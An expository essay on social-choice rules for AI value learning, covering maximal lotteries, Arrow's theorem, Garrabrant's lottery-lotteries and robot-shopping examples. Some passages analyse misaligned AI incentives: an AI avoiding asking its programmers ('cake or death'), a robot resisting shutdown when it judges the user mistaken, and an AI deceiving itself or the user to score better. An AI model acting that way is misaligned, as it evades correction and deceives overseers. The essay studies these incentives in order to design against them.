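Suppose a hostile hypothesis has a probability of 5% and benign hypotheses share the other 95%. A plan that scores 1 under every benign hypothesis then has an expected score of 0.95. If scores have no upper limit, a hostile agent can beat that plan by claiming that its own is worth more than 19, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the hostile plan gets at most 0.05 and loses. But it can still win if there are 95 benign hypotheses with a probability of 1% each, and each gives 1 to a different plan and 0 to all others, because every good plan then gets only 0.01. If each benign hypothesis instead gives 0.5 to the other benign hypotheses' top plans, each good plan gets 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.5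 = 0.48 and beats the hostile one. My Favourite Theory, which follows only the most probable hypothesis, could choose the hostile plan in either case, because no benign hypothesis has a probability above 1%.

Averaging scores between 0 and 1 also limits the damage the malign hypotheses can do, because they can add at most 0.05 to one action's lead over another. An action can therefore win only if its average score among the benign hypotheses is within 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, of the best action's. This guarantee is strong when some actions score near 1 and disastrous ones score near 0, but it is worthless when the benign hypotheses disagree so much that every action averages about 0.01, as in the table's third row.

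Nardo's concern still has some merit. Among billions of possible actions, many may get almost the same score from the benign deliberations, so hostile agents could swing the choice to one whose harm those deliberations overlooked. Even so, averaging seems safer for QACI as Leake and Persson define it, provided that the simulated people give low scores to disasters and reasonable scores to good plans other than their favourite. The case for drawing instead of averaging is stronger in the version Nardo discussed, which replaces the scores with utility functions that have no upper limit.

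Drawing one hypothesis also needs no common scale, because the AI only has to know which policy is best under the hypothesis it draws. (Treating the hypotheses as voters avoids the need for a scale too.) The disadvantage is that the AI never compromises. Suppose the fruit-buying robot in *Maximal lotteries for value learning* could buy a voucher for nine pieces of any fruit instead of ten pieces of one kind. A robot that averages the hypotheses would buy the voucher, which is certain to be worth 9 to her. A robot that draws one hypothesis would instead buy ten pieces of the fruit she wants under that hypothesis, for an expected utility of only 3.3, because ten of the right fruit is better than the voucher under every hypothesis.

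Picking a hypothesis at random is also less drastic than picking a person. A hypothesis describes what everyone wants, so an AI that acts on it can still add up Ann's and Ben's utilities. An AI that picks Ben and does what he likes best ignores Ann, even if it knows exactly what she wants.

Nardo would draw a hypothesis once, when the AI starts work, and keep it. If the AI drew again for every decision, each draw would carry a 5% risk of following a hostile agent. After 14 decisions, the chance that it had followed a hostile agent at least once would be 51%.

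## Maximal lotteries and what they guarantee

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability based on how the options fare against one another in majority votes. The AI only has to know which of any two options each person prefers, so it doesn't need a common scale for comparing people's utilities. A maximal lottery can also choose a compromise that is everybody's second choice, which never happens if the AI draws a person at random and chooses their favorite option, though that method doesn't need a common scale either.

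### A game between options

Suppose a population has three options, A, B and C, unrelated to Ann's and Ben's plans. From best to worst, 40% of voters rank them A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The majority margin of A over B is the share of voters who prefer A to B minus the share who prefer B to A, or 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The table gives the margin of each row's option over each column's.

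| | Over A | Over B | Over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. This population has none, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whichever option the AI picks, most voters would rather have another.

Now imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. If one names A and the other B, the second pays the first 0.30. A player who always named A would lose 0.20 a round to an opponent who always named C, so it is better to mix. A maximal lottery is a mix that no opponent can beat on average. If p(x) is the probability of option x and M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, the lottery p is maximal when

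Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y.

We only have to check single options, because the result against a lottery is an average of the results against the options in it. In this example, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3:

- Against A, it gets 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.
- Against B, it gets 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0.
- Against C, it gets 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.

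In a cycle of three options, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A is the most likely to be chosen because B beats C by the largest margin.

Such a lottery always exists. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any game of this kind, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player can guarantee some average payoff and the second can keep the first from getting more. The two players here are in identical positions, so if one could guarantee a profit, both could, which is impossible. The payoff must therefore be 0. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies the rule to comparing AI agents, points out that linear programming finds an exact solution efficiently even when there are many options.

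If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty, because any lottery that sometimes picked something else would lose to it. There is exactly one maximal lottery whenever the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between two options. With an even number, there may be several. For example, Ann prefers plan A to plan B and Ben prefers B to A, so every lottery between those two plans is maximal, including a fair coin toss, while plans C and D have zero probability. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that if an electorate has several maximal lotteries, adding any one voter with a strict ranking leaves only one.

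Germain Kreweras published a version of the rule in 1965 that considers only which option wins each majority vote, not the margin. It would give A, B and C a one-third chance each. Peter Fishburn proposed the rule independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail, allowing for the size of the margins. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it or close variants.

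### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking for the group. He required the rule to satisfy the Pareto condition and his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which views about a third option can't affect how the group ranks two others. In 1951 he proved that when there are three or more options, only a dictatorship meets these conditions, in which the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular person.

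In the example of A, B and C, majority voting compares two options at a time, as Arrow required, but produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. B then wins with an average of 1.10 points, ahead of A with 1.05 and C with 0.85. But if C drops out, A beats B by 65% to 35%, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

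Allowing lotteries doesn't solve the problem on its own. Kalai and Schmeidler showed in 1977 that a version of Arrow's result still holds for people who maximise expected utility, if there are at least four options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) also drops the requirement that preferences be transitive, so the group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that there is always a best choice among lotteries if preferences are continuous and convex, so the usual objection to such cycles, that they leave the group with no best choice, doesn't apply. Continuous means that tiny changes to two lotteries don't reverse a strict preference between them. Convex means, roughly, that anyone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third.

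Brandl and Brandt then ask which rules meet Arrow's conditions and treat everyone equally, whatever their rankings. They find that with at least four options, such a rule can exist only if each person prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the better result when we draw once from each. With at least five options, the rule must add up these comparisons with equal weights, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries. The group's preference is a sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but each person contributes only +1, −1 or 0 for each pair of options.

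The probabilities in a lottery can also be used as shares of a budget, in which case nobody has to draw lots. In one of the paper's examples, 100 delegates have four proposals for dividing a nation's taxes, and majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The rule mixes these three in proportions of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which gives education 25% of the money, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%. The calculation ignores possible diminishing returns from extra spending on one department.

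The condition on how people compare lotteries is a serious restriction. Ann was indifferent between vanilla ice cream and a 62.5% chance of chocolate. Under Brandl and Brandt's condition, she would have to be indifferent at 50%, however much or little she liked vanilla. Her preferences among lotteries could also form a cycle. Suppose she ranks four desserts from first to fourth, and compares these lotteries:

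1. The third dessert for certain.
2. A 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the fourth.
3. A 60% chance of the second and a 40% chance of the fourth.

The certain dessert is better than the result of lottery 2 with probability 60%. Lottery 2 gives her a better dessert than lottery 3 with probability 40% and a worse one with probability 36%, and they tie the rest of the time. Yet lottery 3 gives her something better than the certain dessert with probability 60%.

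Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna (2018), who found significant evidence that people compare lotteries this way. These experiments support the condition as a description of some choices, but they don't justify disregarding how much people want things. For people who maximise expected utility, Brandl and Brandt show that an equal-treatment version of Arrow's conditions can hold only if each person sorts the options into at most two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With at least four options, the only rule that then satisfies these conditions is approval voting, which ranks options by how many people find them acceptable.

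### Merging groups and copying options

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, derive the same rule from different conditions. One condition is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, it must also be a possible choice for the combined group. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that is unbeaten in both groups is also unbeaten when they merge.

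Their other condition concerns clones, which are options that are next to each other in every voter's ranking. Adding a clone of B must not change the probabilities of A and C, and the clones must share B's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Suppose the AI could carry out B in blue ink or in black, and 60% of voters prefer blue. If these two versions were the only options, blue would win for certain, so the blue version gets all of B's 20%, while A keeps its 50% and C its 30%.

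The Borda count fails this test. If someone adds a copy of A that every voter ranks just below the original, points run from 3 down to 0. A's average rises to 2.05 while B and C get 1.45 each, so A wins instead of B. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the result by listing the same option twice. This problem also affects language models, because the usual way of training them on people's comparisons ranks answers much as the Borda count does, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

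Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule without lotteries satisfies both conditions, provided it doesn't declare ties too often. Once lotteries are allowed, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both. Random dictatorship passes the merging test but fails the clone test. If the 35% who rank B first all prefer black ink, it gives all of B's 35% to black, even if the other 65% of voters prefer blue. A rule that cubes every margin before computing the lottery handles clones correctly but not merging. It would give A, B and C about 78%, 5% and 17%.

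The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend it to a finite number of voters, but the proof still requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of possible options is finite, other rules can also meet the conditions, although the lotteries they choose must be close to maximal.

Clones seem the more pressing concern for an AI, because the designers or the AI will draw up the list of options. A rule that resists clones also avoids the problem with variance normalisation, where plan A lost when it was listed twice, in two colours of ink.

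### Turning out to vote

Under some voting rules, a person can get a better result by not voting. Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that this can happen under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner and doesn't use chance, if there are enough options and voters. Brandt (2019), in a talk also called *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, lists a joint paper with Brandl and Hofbauer that uses this impossibility to argue for maximal lotteries.

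Suppose the AI would choose lottery p if a group votes and lottery q if the group abstains. Among all voters, p doesn't lose to q, because p is maximal. Among the voters outside the group, q doesn't lose to p, because q is maximal for them. So p can't lose to q within the group, and its members can't all think that q is more likely to give them the better result.

This guarantee uses the same way of comparing lotteries as the theorem on Arrow's conditions, and it doesn't extend to expected utility. Suppose the original example has 100 voters, and another joins who prefers A to B and B to C. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 50%, 20% and 30% to about 50.5%, 18.8% and 30.7%. If the new voter likes A and B almost equally but strongly dislikes C, voting lowers her expected utility.

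### Finding the lottery with an urn

Nobody has to collect full rankings to use the rule. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a way to approximate it with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option is better.
2. That option becomes the group's decision for the round.
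3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back.
4. Once in a while, someone draws one ball and gives it a random label instead.

Apart from the random relabelling, the share of balls labelled x changes on average in proportion to

p(x) · Σᵧ M(x, y) · p(y),

where p now stands for the shares in the urn. An option therefore spreads when it tends to beat the other balls. If the urn starts with equal numbers of A, B and C, the sums are about 0.03 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.10 for C, so B spreads fastest at first. As B becomes more common, A does better because it beats B, and then C does better because it beats A. At 50%, 20% and 30%, all three sums are zero and the shares have no tendency to change.

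The random relabelling is essential because without it, every option but one would eventually disappear from the urn for good. Brandl and Brandt prove that if relabelling is rare enough and the urn is then made large enough, the urn's contents will be close to a maximal lottery in almost every round. The frequencies of the group's decisions will also be close to it.

In one simulation, 900 voters had a Condorcet winner among three options and the urn held 50 balls. From round 177 on, at least 90% of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds, and only 160 voters had answered a question by then. Cycles need far more balls and rounds. Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds to illustrate a cycle of three equally strong options, and 50,000 balls and ten million rounds for an example with four options.

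The urn adjusts when voters join, leave or change their minds. This suits a group that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next. It suits a single irreversible decision much less well, because any one round can produce an option that everybody likes less than another.

### Misreporting and unwelcome support

In a cycle, each option's probability depends on the margin between the others, so extra support for an option can lower its probability. Suppose 40% of voters rank the options A, B, C; 30% rank them B, C, A; 20% rank them C, A, B; and 10% rank them C, B, A. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, so the lottery gives A 50% and B and C 25% each. If the last group moves A above B, the margin of A over B rises to 0.4, and A's probability falls to 40%, with 20% for B and 40% for C.

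The voters who moved A up could also gain by doing so dishonestly. If their true ranking is C, B, A, the lie makes C more likely and A less likely, which benefits them under any utilities consistent with that ranking. A table of eleven voting paradoxes in Brandt's talk lists maximal lotteries as avoiding the extra-support paradox, but this is the only such entry in brackets. A Condorcet winner can't lose from extra support, because its margins only grow.

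Brandl and colleagues mention that nobody can manipulate the rule when there is a Condorcet winner. This is true of a single voter who compares lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result, but not of one who maximises expected utility. Suppose three voters have the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats both other options, so it wins for certain. If the second voter claims to prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle and each option gets a probability of 1/3. If her utilities are 1 for B, 0.1 for A and 0 for C, lying raises her expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.37.

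Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, is the only rule that gives people no reason to lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another.

### How often chance decides

Maximal lotteries leave the result to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that cycles are possible in real elections but probably not widespread. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and a preference model common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. An AI choosing among a huge number of policies might therefore have to rely on chance much more often than a government election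 would.

However, the lottery usually gives only a few options any chance of winning. In the same research, the average was fewer than four, even when there were as many as 30 options. Random dictatorship, by contrast, gives a chance to every option that is anyone's favourite.

People might still object to making decisions by lottery. The ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and regarded it as a mark of democracy, but Brandl and colleagues admit that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial. They also note that people who dislike risk may object more to a single draw than to a long series of draws in which luck evens out.

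### Compared with the alternatives

The table compares the rule with random dictatorship and with a sum of range-normalised utilities. The second and third rows use earlier examples. Carol's utilities are 1 for plan A and 0.99 for plan B, and Ben names B as his favourite. In the last row, three people each give utility 1 to a different favourite, 0.01 to the same second choice, and 0 to everything else.

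| Case | Random dictatorship | Sum of utilities | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of A, B and C | 40%, 35%, 25% | A if everyone's second choice is worth less than 1/3, B if more | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Nine people want one plan, one wants another | 90% for the majority's plan | Majority's plan | Majority's plan |
| Ann, Ben and Carol | 2/3 for plan A, 1/3 for plan B | Plan B | Plan A |
| Three favourites, poor second choice | 1/3 for each favourite | The favourites tie | Second choice |

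Maximal lotteries ignore how strongly people feel. For Ann, Ben and Carol, plan B has the higher total utility, at 2.09 against 2, but the maximal lottery picks plan A with certainty because two of the three prefer it. The advantage is that nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly, and the choice of units or normalisation doesn't affect the result.

The last row is more troubling. The second choice beats each favourite by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery picks it and everyone gets a utility of 0.01. Drawing one of the favourites at random would give each person an expected utility of 1/3. All three would prefer the draw, so the rule violates the Pareto condition as Harsanyi applied it to lotteries. Maximal lotteries are still efficient in the weaker sense that Brandl and colleagues use, which is that no other lottery is better for everyone under all the utility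 functions that fit the voters' rankings. If the draw were on the ballot as a separate option, it would beat the second choice unanimously.

If an AI knows people's utilities and can compare them, this is a strong reason to prefer a sum. The case for maximal lotteries is stronger when the AI knows only people's rankings, or when people don't trust anyone to set the scale for comparing their utilities.

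The rule also protects most people from a few fanatics. If 1% of the population want Hell and everyone else would prefer any other option, Hell loses every majority vote, so it has no chance of being chosen. Random dictatorship would give it a 1% chance. The fanatics also can't exploit a disagreement point, because the rule doesn't use one. But if 51% of people wanted to punish the other 49%, and no other option could beat the punishment in a majority vote, the maximal lottery would choose it with certainty. Random dictatorship would give the minority a 49% chance of escape, and a sum of utilities could protect them if the majority only mildly preferred the punishment.

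## Voting over an AI's policies

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* uses utility functions, rather than people, as the voters in a maximal lottery. An AI serves one person and is unsure what she wants. Each utility function she might have gets a share of the vote equal to its probability, and the candidates are the policies the AI could follow.

### Fruit for one person

In the essay's example, a robot has to buy fruit for a woman who likes exactly one of apples, bananas and oranges. It can buy ten of one kind or a basket with one of each. To choose, the robot imagines a game against a second robot in an identical world. Each robot picks a policy, and the one whose purchase the woman would like better wins. A random draw settles ties.

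Suppose one robot buys the basket and the other buys ten apples. The basket loses by ten pieces to one if the woman likes apples, but wins by one piece to none if she likes bananas or oranges. Each fruit has a 1/3 probability of being the one she likes, so the basket wins by 2/3 to 1/3. It beats ten bananas and ten oranges by the same margin, so it is a Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. An AI that averaged across the hypotheses would never buy the basket.

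This result depends on pooling the hypotheses into one electorate. If the robot instead held a separate vote within each hypothesis and then drew a hypothesis at random, each vote would have a single voter, who would want ten of her favourite fruit, so the robot would bring home ten of a random fruit. On average, this would give the woman more than three times as much utility as the basket. The pooled vote doesn't take amounts into account, so even a basket with one slice of each fruit would win by 2/3 to 1/3.

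Pooling can be a strong defence against improbable hypotheses. Suppose hostile agents control hypotheses with a total probability of 5%, and each of 95 benign hypotheses has a probability of 1% and favours a different plan. If every benign hypothesis ranks the hostile plan last, that plan loses to any other by 95% to 5%, however small the differences in utility. The defence fails if each benign hypothesis ranks its own plan first and all the others equal, because the hostile plan then beats any benign plan by 5% to 1%.

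### Why the robot would want to ask

The essay's main theorem is that free information about the user never hurts an AI that follows this rule. Suppose the robot can check whether there is an apple corer in the kitchen drawer. The woman has utility function Uᵢ with probability pᵢ, and if she does, she owns a corer with probability qᵢ. Let a be a policy that no other policy beats once the robot has found a corer, and b a policy that no other policy beats once it has found none. By the theorem, no policy beats "look in the drawer, then follow a if there is a corer and b if there isn't".

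To prove it, we compare this plan with any rival policy r. Write dᵢ(a, r) for the chance that a does better than r according to Uᵢ, minus the chance that it does worse. The plan's margin over r is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ · dᵢ(a, r) + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) · dᵢ(b, r).

The left-hand sum is the probability of a corer multiplied by the margin of a over r when there is one. It can't be negative, because nothing beats a in that case. The right-hand sum can't be negative either, because nothing beats b when there is no corer.

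Suppose the woman owns a corer with probability 80% if she likes apples and 10% if she likes bananas or oranges. If the robot finds one, the probability that she likes apples rises to 80%, and ten apples beat the basket by 80% to 20%. If it finds none, bananas and oranges have a probability of 45% each, and the basket still beats ten of either by 55% to 45%. So the robot should look, then buy apples if it finds a corer and the basket if it doesn't. This policy beats always buying the basket by 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, because the robot finds a corer with probability 1/3, and apples then win by 0.6.

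The theorem matters because some AIs that learn what to value would have a reason not to ask their programmers what is right. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a problem called "cake or death", after a sketch by Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right.

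The AI's current values are divided, so it values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to provide the cake or cause the deaths, for an average value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post on the problem, traces the mistake to using current values to judge actions that the AI will take after its values have changed. If the AI judges each result by the values that are correct in that case, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, so the AI asks.

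The problem can return in a subtler form if the AI has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake" but changes its values only when it hears the answer. It then values asking at 1 and still values causing three deaths without asking at 1.5. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the AI does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. An AI that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already give the cake utility function the probability it would give it after hearing the answer.

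Armstrong adds that the condition must hold given any fact the AI might learn. Suppose either cakes or deaths are easy to produce and the other is hard, and the AI will find out which is which before acting. It can produce three of the easy one or one of the hard one. If it is told that the moral choice is the hard one, it will produce one cake or one death instead of three. It would therefore prefer not to be told, even though the information leaves cake and death equally likely to be the moral choice.

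An AI that votes over policies has no such reason to stay ignorant. The policy "ask, then do what is right" ties with "cause three deaths" if deaths are right, and beats it if cake is right. The essay on maximal lotteries also describes an AI that can attempt one cake or one death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. Learning that the right task is the hard one can't make this AI lose, and learning this helps if the AI will discover which task is hard before it starts.

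But an AI that averages also has an incentive to ask, provided it meets Armstrong's condition, so this incentive isn't a reason to prefer voting to averaging. Under both methods, the AI benefits from learning if it starts with fixed probabilities for what its user wants and lets only evidence change them.

The proposal uses the woman's initial utility function to evaluate every result, so the robot gains nothing by changing her tastes. It also has a reason to avoid accidentally changing them before it has learned them. If her tastes change naturally, however, the robot will keep serving the ones she had at the start. The essay suggests limiting each episode to a few days so that her tastes don't move far from those initial ones.

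If she tries to switch the robot off, it could treat her attempt as evidence that it is doing harm, and stop. But it might also resist if it concludes that she has made a mistake, for instance because she thinks it stole a purse that has fallen under the couch. It would then help her find the purse instead of shutting down, which is fine only if the robot is right that she is mistaken.

### What the robot must already know

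Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is another way to make an AI want to learn. It treats the interaction as a game in which only the human knows the utility function that determines both players' payoffs. The essay objects that this method assumes the human plays optimally and recognizes any manipulation. Voting over policies avoids that assumption, but the AI must start with a sensible model of the world and give some probability to the woman's real utility function. For example, a robot that was almost sure she hated talking and being watched would struggle to learn anything about her.

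A commenter on *Maximal lotteries for value learning* argues that the proposal skips the hardest part, which is finding the probabilities qᵢ. The theorem takes them as given, and in the example they came from knowing how often people who like apples own a corer. A real robot would need information about what every action of its user suggests about her wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't get this from her behaviour alone.

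The commenter also considers letting the AI work out the missing rule. A clever AI might well learn how people's actions relate to their wishes, but its objective need not depend on that knowledge. Training could produce an AI that infers people's wishes in a way that scores perfectly on every training example but goes wrong elsewhere. The commenter thinks the proposal could still be useful as an outer layer that softens the errors of a system that already infers people's wishes nearly correctly.

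### An odd attitude to risk

Even if the AI knows exactly what its user wants, it won't maximise her expected utility. Suppose her utility is the amount of money she has, and the AI can get her either $10 for certain or a 10% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $100 on average, but the $10 does better 90% of the time, so the AI takes the $10. The same AI would give up a certain $100 for a 60% chance of $101, so ordinary caution doesn't explain its choices.

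More generally, suppose one policy has a chance x of a larger sum and another has an independent chance y of a smaller sum. The larger sum wins whenever it arrives, which has probability x. The smaller sum wins only if it arrives and the larger one doesn't, which has probability y(1 − x). The AI therefore prefers the chance of the larger sum when x > y(1 − x), or

x > y / (1 + y).

If the smaller sum is certain, the AI would choose the larger sum only if its probability, x, is above 1/2. If the smaller sum has a 10% chance, x has to be above 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the AI would choose a 10% chance of $1 over a 9% chance of $1 million.

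Repetition reduces the problem, though it can't help with a single irreversible choice. Someone who takes the 10% chance of $1,000 seven times has a 52% chance of winning at least once, so they will more likely than not end up with more than someone who collects $10 seven times. As the number of gambles in an episode grows, the winning policy approaches the one with the highest expected utility.

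The rule also doesn't account for how bad the outcome is for the losing side. If there is a 51% chance that the woman slightly prefers peanut cake to plain cake and a 49% chance that she is dangerously allergic to peanuts, the robot buys the peanut cake.

An obvious repair is to compare policies by their expected utility instead of their actual results. The essay considers this but points out that the expectations would have to come from someone's beliefs. The robot could then win by deluding itself about how good its plan was, if the beliefs were its own, or by deceiving the woman, if they were hers.

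One possible fix is to use the beliefs the robot had at the start, just as the proposal uses the woman's original utility function. The robot would then gain nothing by deceiving itself later, though any errors in its starting beliefs would remain. The designers would also have to decide what counts as one hypothesis. If "she wants money" is a single voter, that voter prefers the gamble, which is worth $100 on average. If they split it into ten equally likely voters, one for each way the gamble could turn out, nine of the ten prefer the $10. An AI that averages on a fixed scale makes the same choice either way.

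### Many people, each uncertain

To serve several people, the AI can treat each pair of a person and a hypothesis about that person's utility function as a voter. With n people, each pair gets a vote share of P(h)/n, where P(h) is the probability the AI gives the hypothesis. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann wants x and a 40% chance that she wants y, and is sure that Ben wants y. Ann's two possible utility functions then get 30% and 20% of the vote, Ben's gets 50%, and y wins by 70% to 30%.

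Voting within each hypothesis and then picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability would give a worse result here. Ann and Ben tie under the 60% hypothesis, and both want y under the 40% hypothesis. If the AI breaks the tie with a coin toss, x has a 30% chance of being chosen, even though it has no more supporters than y under either hypothesis.

The pooled vote doesn't help people whom the AI understands poorly. Ann's two shares mostly cancel, leaving a net 10 points for x against Ben's 50 for y. She therefore has a fifth of his influence, the same as when the AI averaged her utilities without rescaling them. If some hypotheses contain more people than others, the designers also still have to decide whether those hypotheses get more votes.

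Pooling can also favour a plan that most people probably oppose. Suppose there is a 60% chance that 40% of people want some plan, and a 40% chance that 70% of them do. The plan's pooled vote share is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52, so it wins, even though there is a 60% chance that it would lose a real vote.

### Lotteries over lotteries

Maximal lotteries sometimes choose an option that everyone would exchange for a random draw. In an example from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, three voters each want to lead, and their shared second choice is anarchy. Each gets a utility of 1 from leading and 0 from being led by someone else. The maximal lottery picks anarchy even when it gives each voter less utility than the 1/3 they would expect from drawing a leader at random. In 2022 Garrabrant proposed fixing this by putting every possible lottery on the ballot along with the ordinary options.

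Rankings can't reveal this, because the voters would rank the options the same way if anarchy were worth 0.99. Voters have to report their utilities, or at least which lotteries they prefer. Nobody has to compare one voter's utilities with another's, because the rule depends only on which of two lotteries each voter prefers.

Garrabrant calls a probability distribution over lotteries a lottery-lottery. To compare two of them, we draw one lottery from each and pick a random voter, who supports the lottery with the higher expected utility. A maximal lottery-lottery is one that no other lottery-lottery beats. The AI would draw a lottery from it, and then draw an option from that lottery.

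The fruit example shows that one layer of chance isn't enough, because no lottery over the fruits beats all the others. An even draw among ten apples, ten bananas and ten oranges is worth 10/3 under every hypothesis, so it beats the basket unanimously. But a coin toss between apples and bananas beats the even draw by two votes to one. Buying bananas with probability 60% and oranges with probability 40% beats the coin toss, and a toss between apples and oranges beats that.

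This is a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two officers divide equal forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Here the voters are the battlefields, and the expected utilities that a lottery gives them are the forces. A known solution for three battlefields is to divide the forces at random, with each share equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the robot sets the fruits' probabilities this way, a rival lottery that buys apples with probability c has at most a 1.5c chance of winning the apple voter's support. The rival's three probabilities add up to 1, so it can expect at most 1.5 of the three votes, which is a tie. Averaged over the random draws, the robot buys each fruit with probability 1/3.

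If the robot could buy a voucher for nine pieces of any fruit, the rule would choose the voucher, because no lottery over single fruits can be worth more than 9 to two voters at once. So the rule distinguishes the voucher from the basket, which an ordinary maximal lottery can't do. But it still follows majorities, even when they favor an option that is worse on average. A basket worth 4 under every hypothesis is better on average than any lottery over single fruits, but it loses to a coin toss between apples and bananas because the toss is worth 5 to two of the three voters.

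Nobody in these discussions has proved that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* proves that one exists for any finite list of lotteries, using the same kind of two-player game that guarantees ordinary maximal lotteries. With infinitely many choices, such a game may have no solution. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, neither has a best strategy. Solutions usually exist when the choices form a closed, bounded set and small changes in strategy have small effects. But here a tiny change in a lottery can turn a voter's support into a tie and then into opposition. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched the research on auctions, where a slightly higher bid can similarly turn a loss into a win, but found nothing they could apply.

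The AI could still use the rule by limiting the ballot to lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of, say, 1%. With an odd number of voters and no accidental ties, each such ballot has exactly one solution. Garrabrant computed two approximations for an example with three candidates and three voters. One gave the candidates probabilities of 26.2%, 41.5% and 32.3%, and the other gave them 26.3%, 41.7% and 32.0%. He took the similarity as slight evidence that the solutions converge to a limit as the steps between allowed probabilities shrink. He suspects this limit has a fractal structure.

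Attempts to prove the general claim have not succeeded. One commenter offered a proof but withdrew it after finding counterexamples to its strategy. Another found a weaker definition that guarantees a solution, but it only requires the rule to choose a unanimous favourite half the time. A later comment shows that if a simpler conjecture is true, some lottery-lotteries come as close as we like to being unbeaten, but that conjecture is also unproven.

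A mathematician who writes as Lorxus published an existence proof for a different rule, which maximises the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. With equal voters, this means maximising the product of their utilities, as Nash's bargaining rule does when the disagreement point is worth 0 to everyone. Lorxus later conceded that the proof doesn't settle Garrabrant's conjecture. In a second post, Lorxus argues that the new rule's solution is probably not unique, since any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Many of these solutions differ only in how the two layers of chance combine to produce each option's final probability, and the geometric mean depends only on that final probability.

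### What a majority can do to everyone else

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues count respect for the majority's preferences as a desirable property that the standard method of training language models lacks. Thomas Cederborg considers this property dangerous. He objects that a maximal lottery would let a 51% majority impose terrible harm on everyone else to satisfy a slight preference.

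Suppose the only two plans are one that ruins the lives of 49 people out of 100 and one that harms nobody. Those 49 get a utility of 0 from the harmful plan and 1 from the harmless one. The other 51 get 1 from the harmful plan and 0.99 from the harmless one. The table shows how often each rule would choose the harmful plan.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% |
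| Maximal lottery-lottery | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 51% |
| Sum of the utilities as given | 0% |
| Sum after range normalisation | 100% |
| Nash's rule, disagreement worth 0 to everyone | 0% |
| Nash's rule, disagreement worth each person's worst plan | 51% |

A sum of utilities protects the minority only if the utilities reflect how slight the bloc's preference is. Range normalisation over only these two plans stretches the bloc's gap from 0.01 to 1. If the list also included a plan worth 0 to the bloc, the gap would stay at 0.01 and the harmless plan would win easily.

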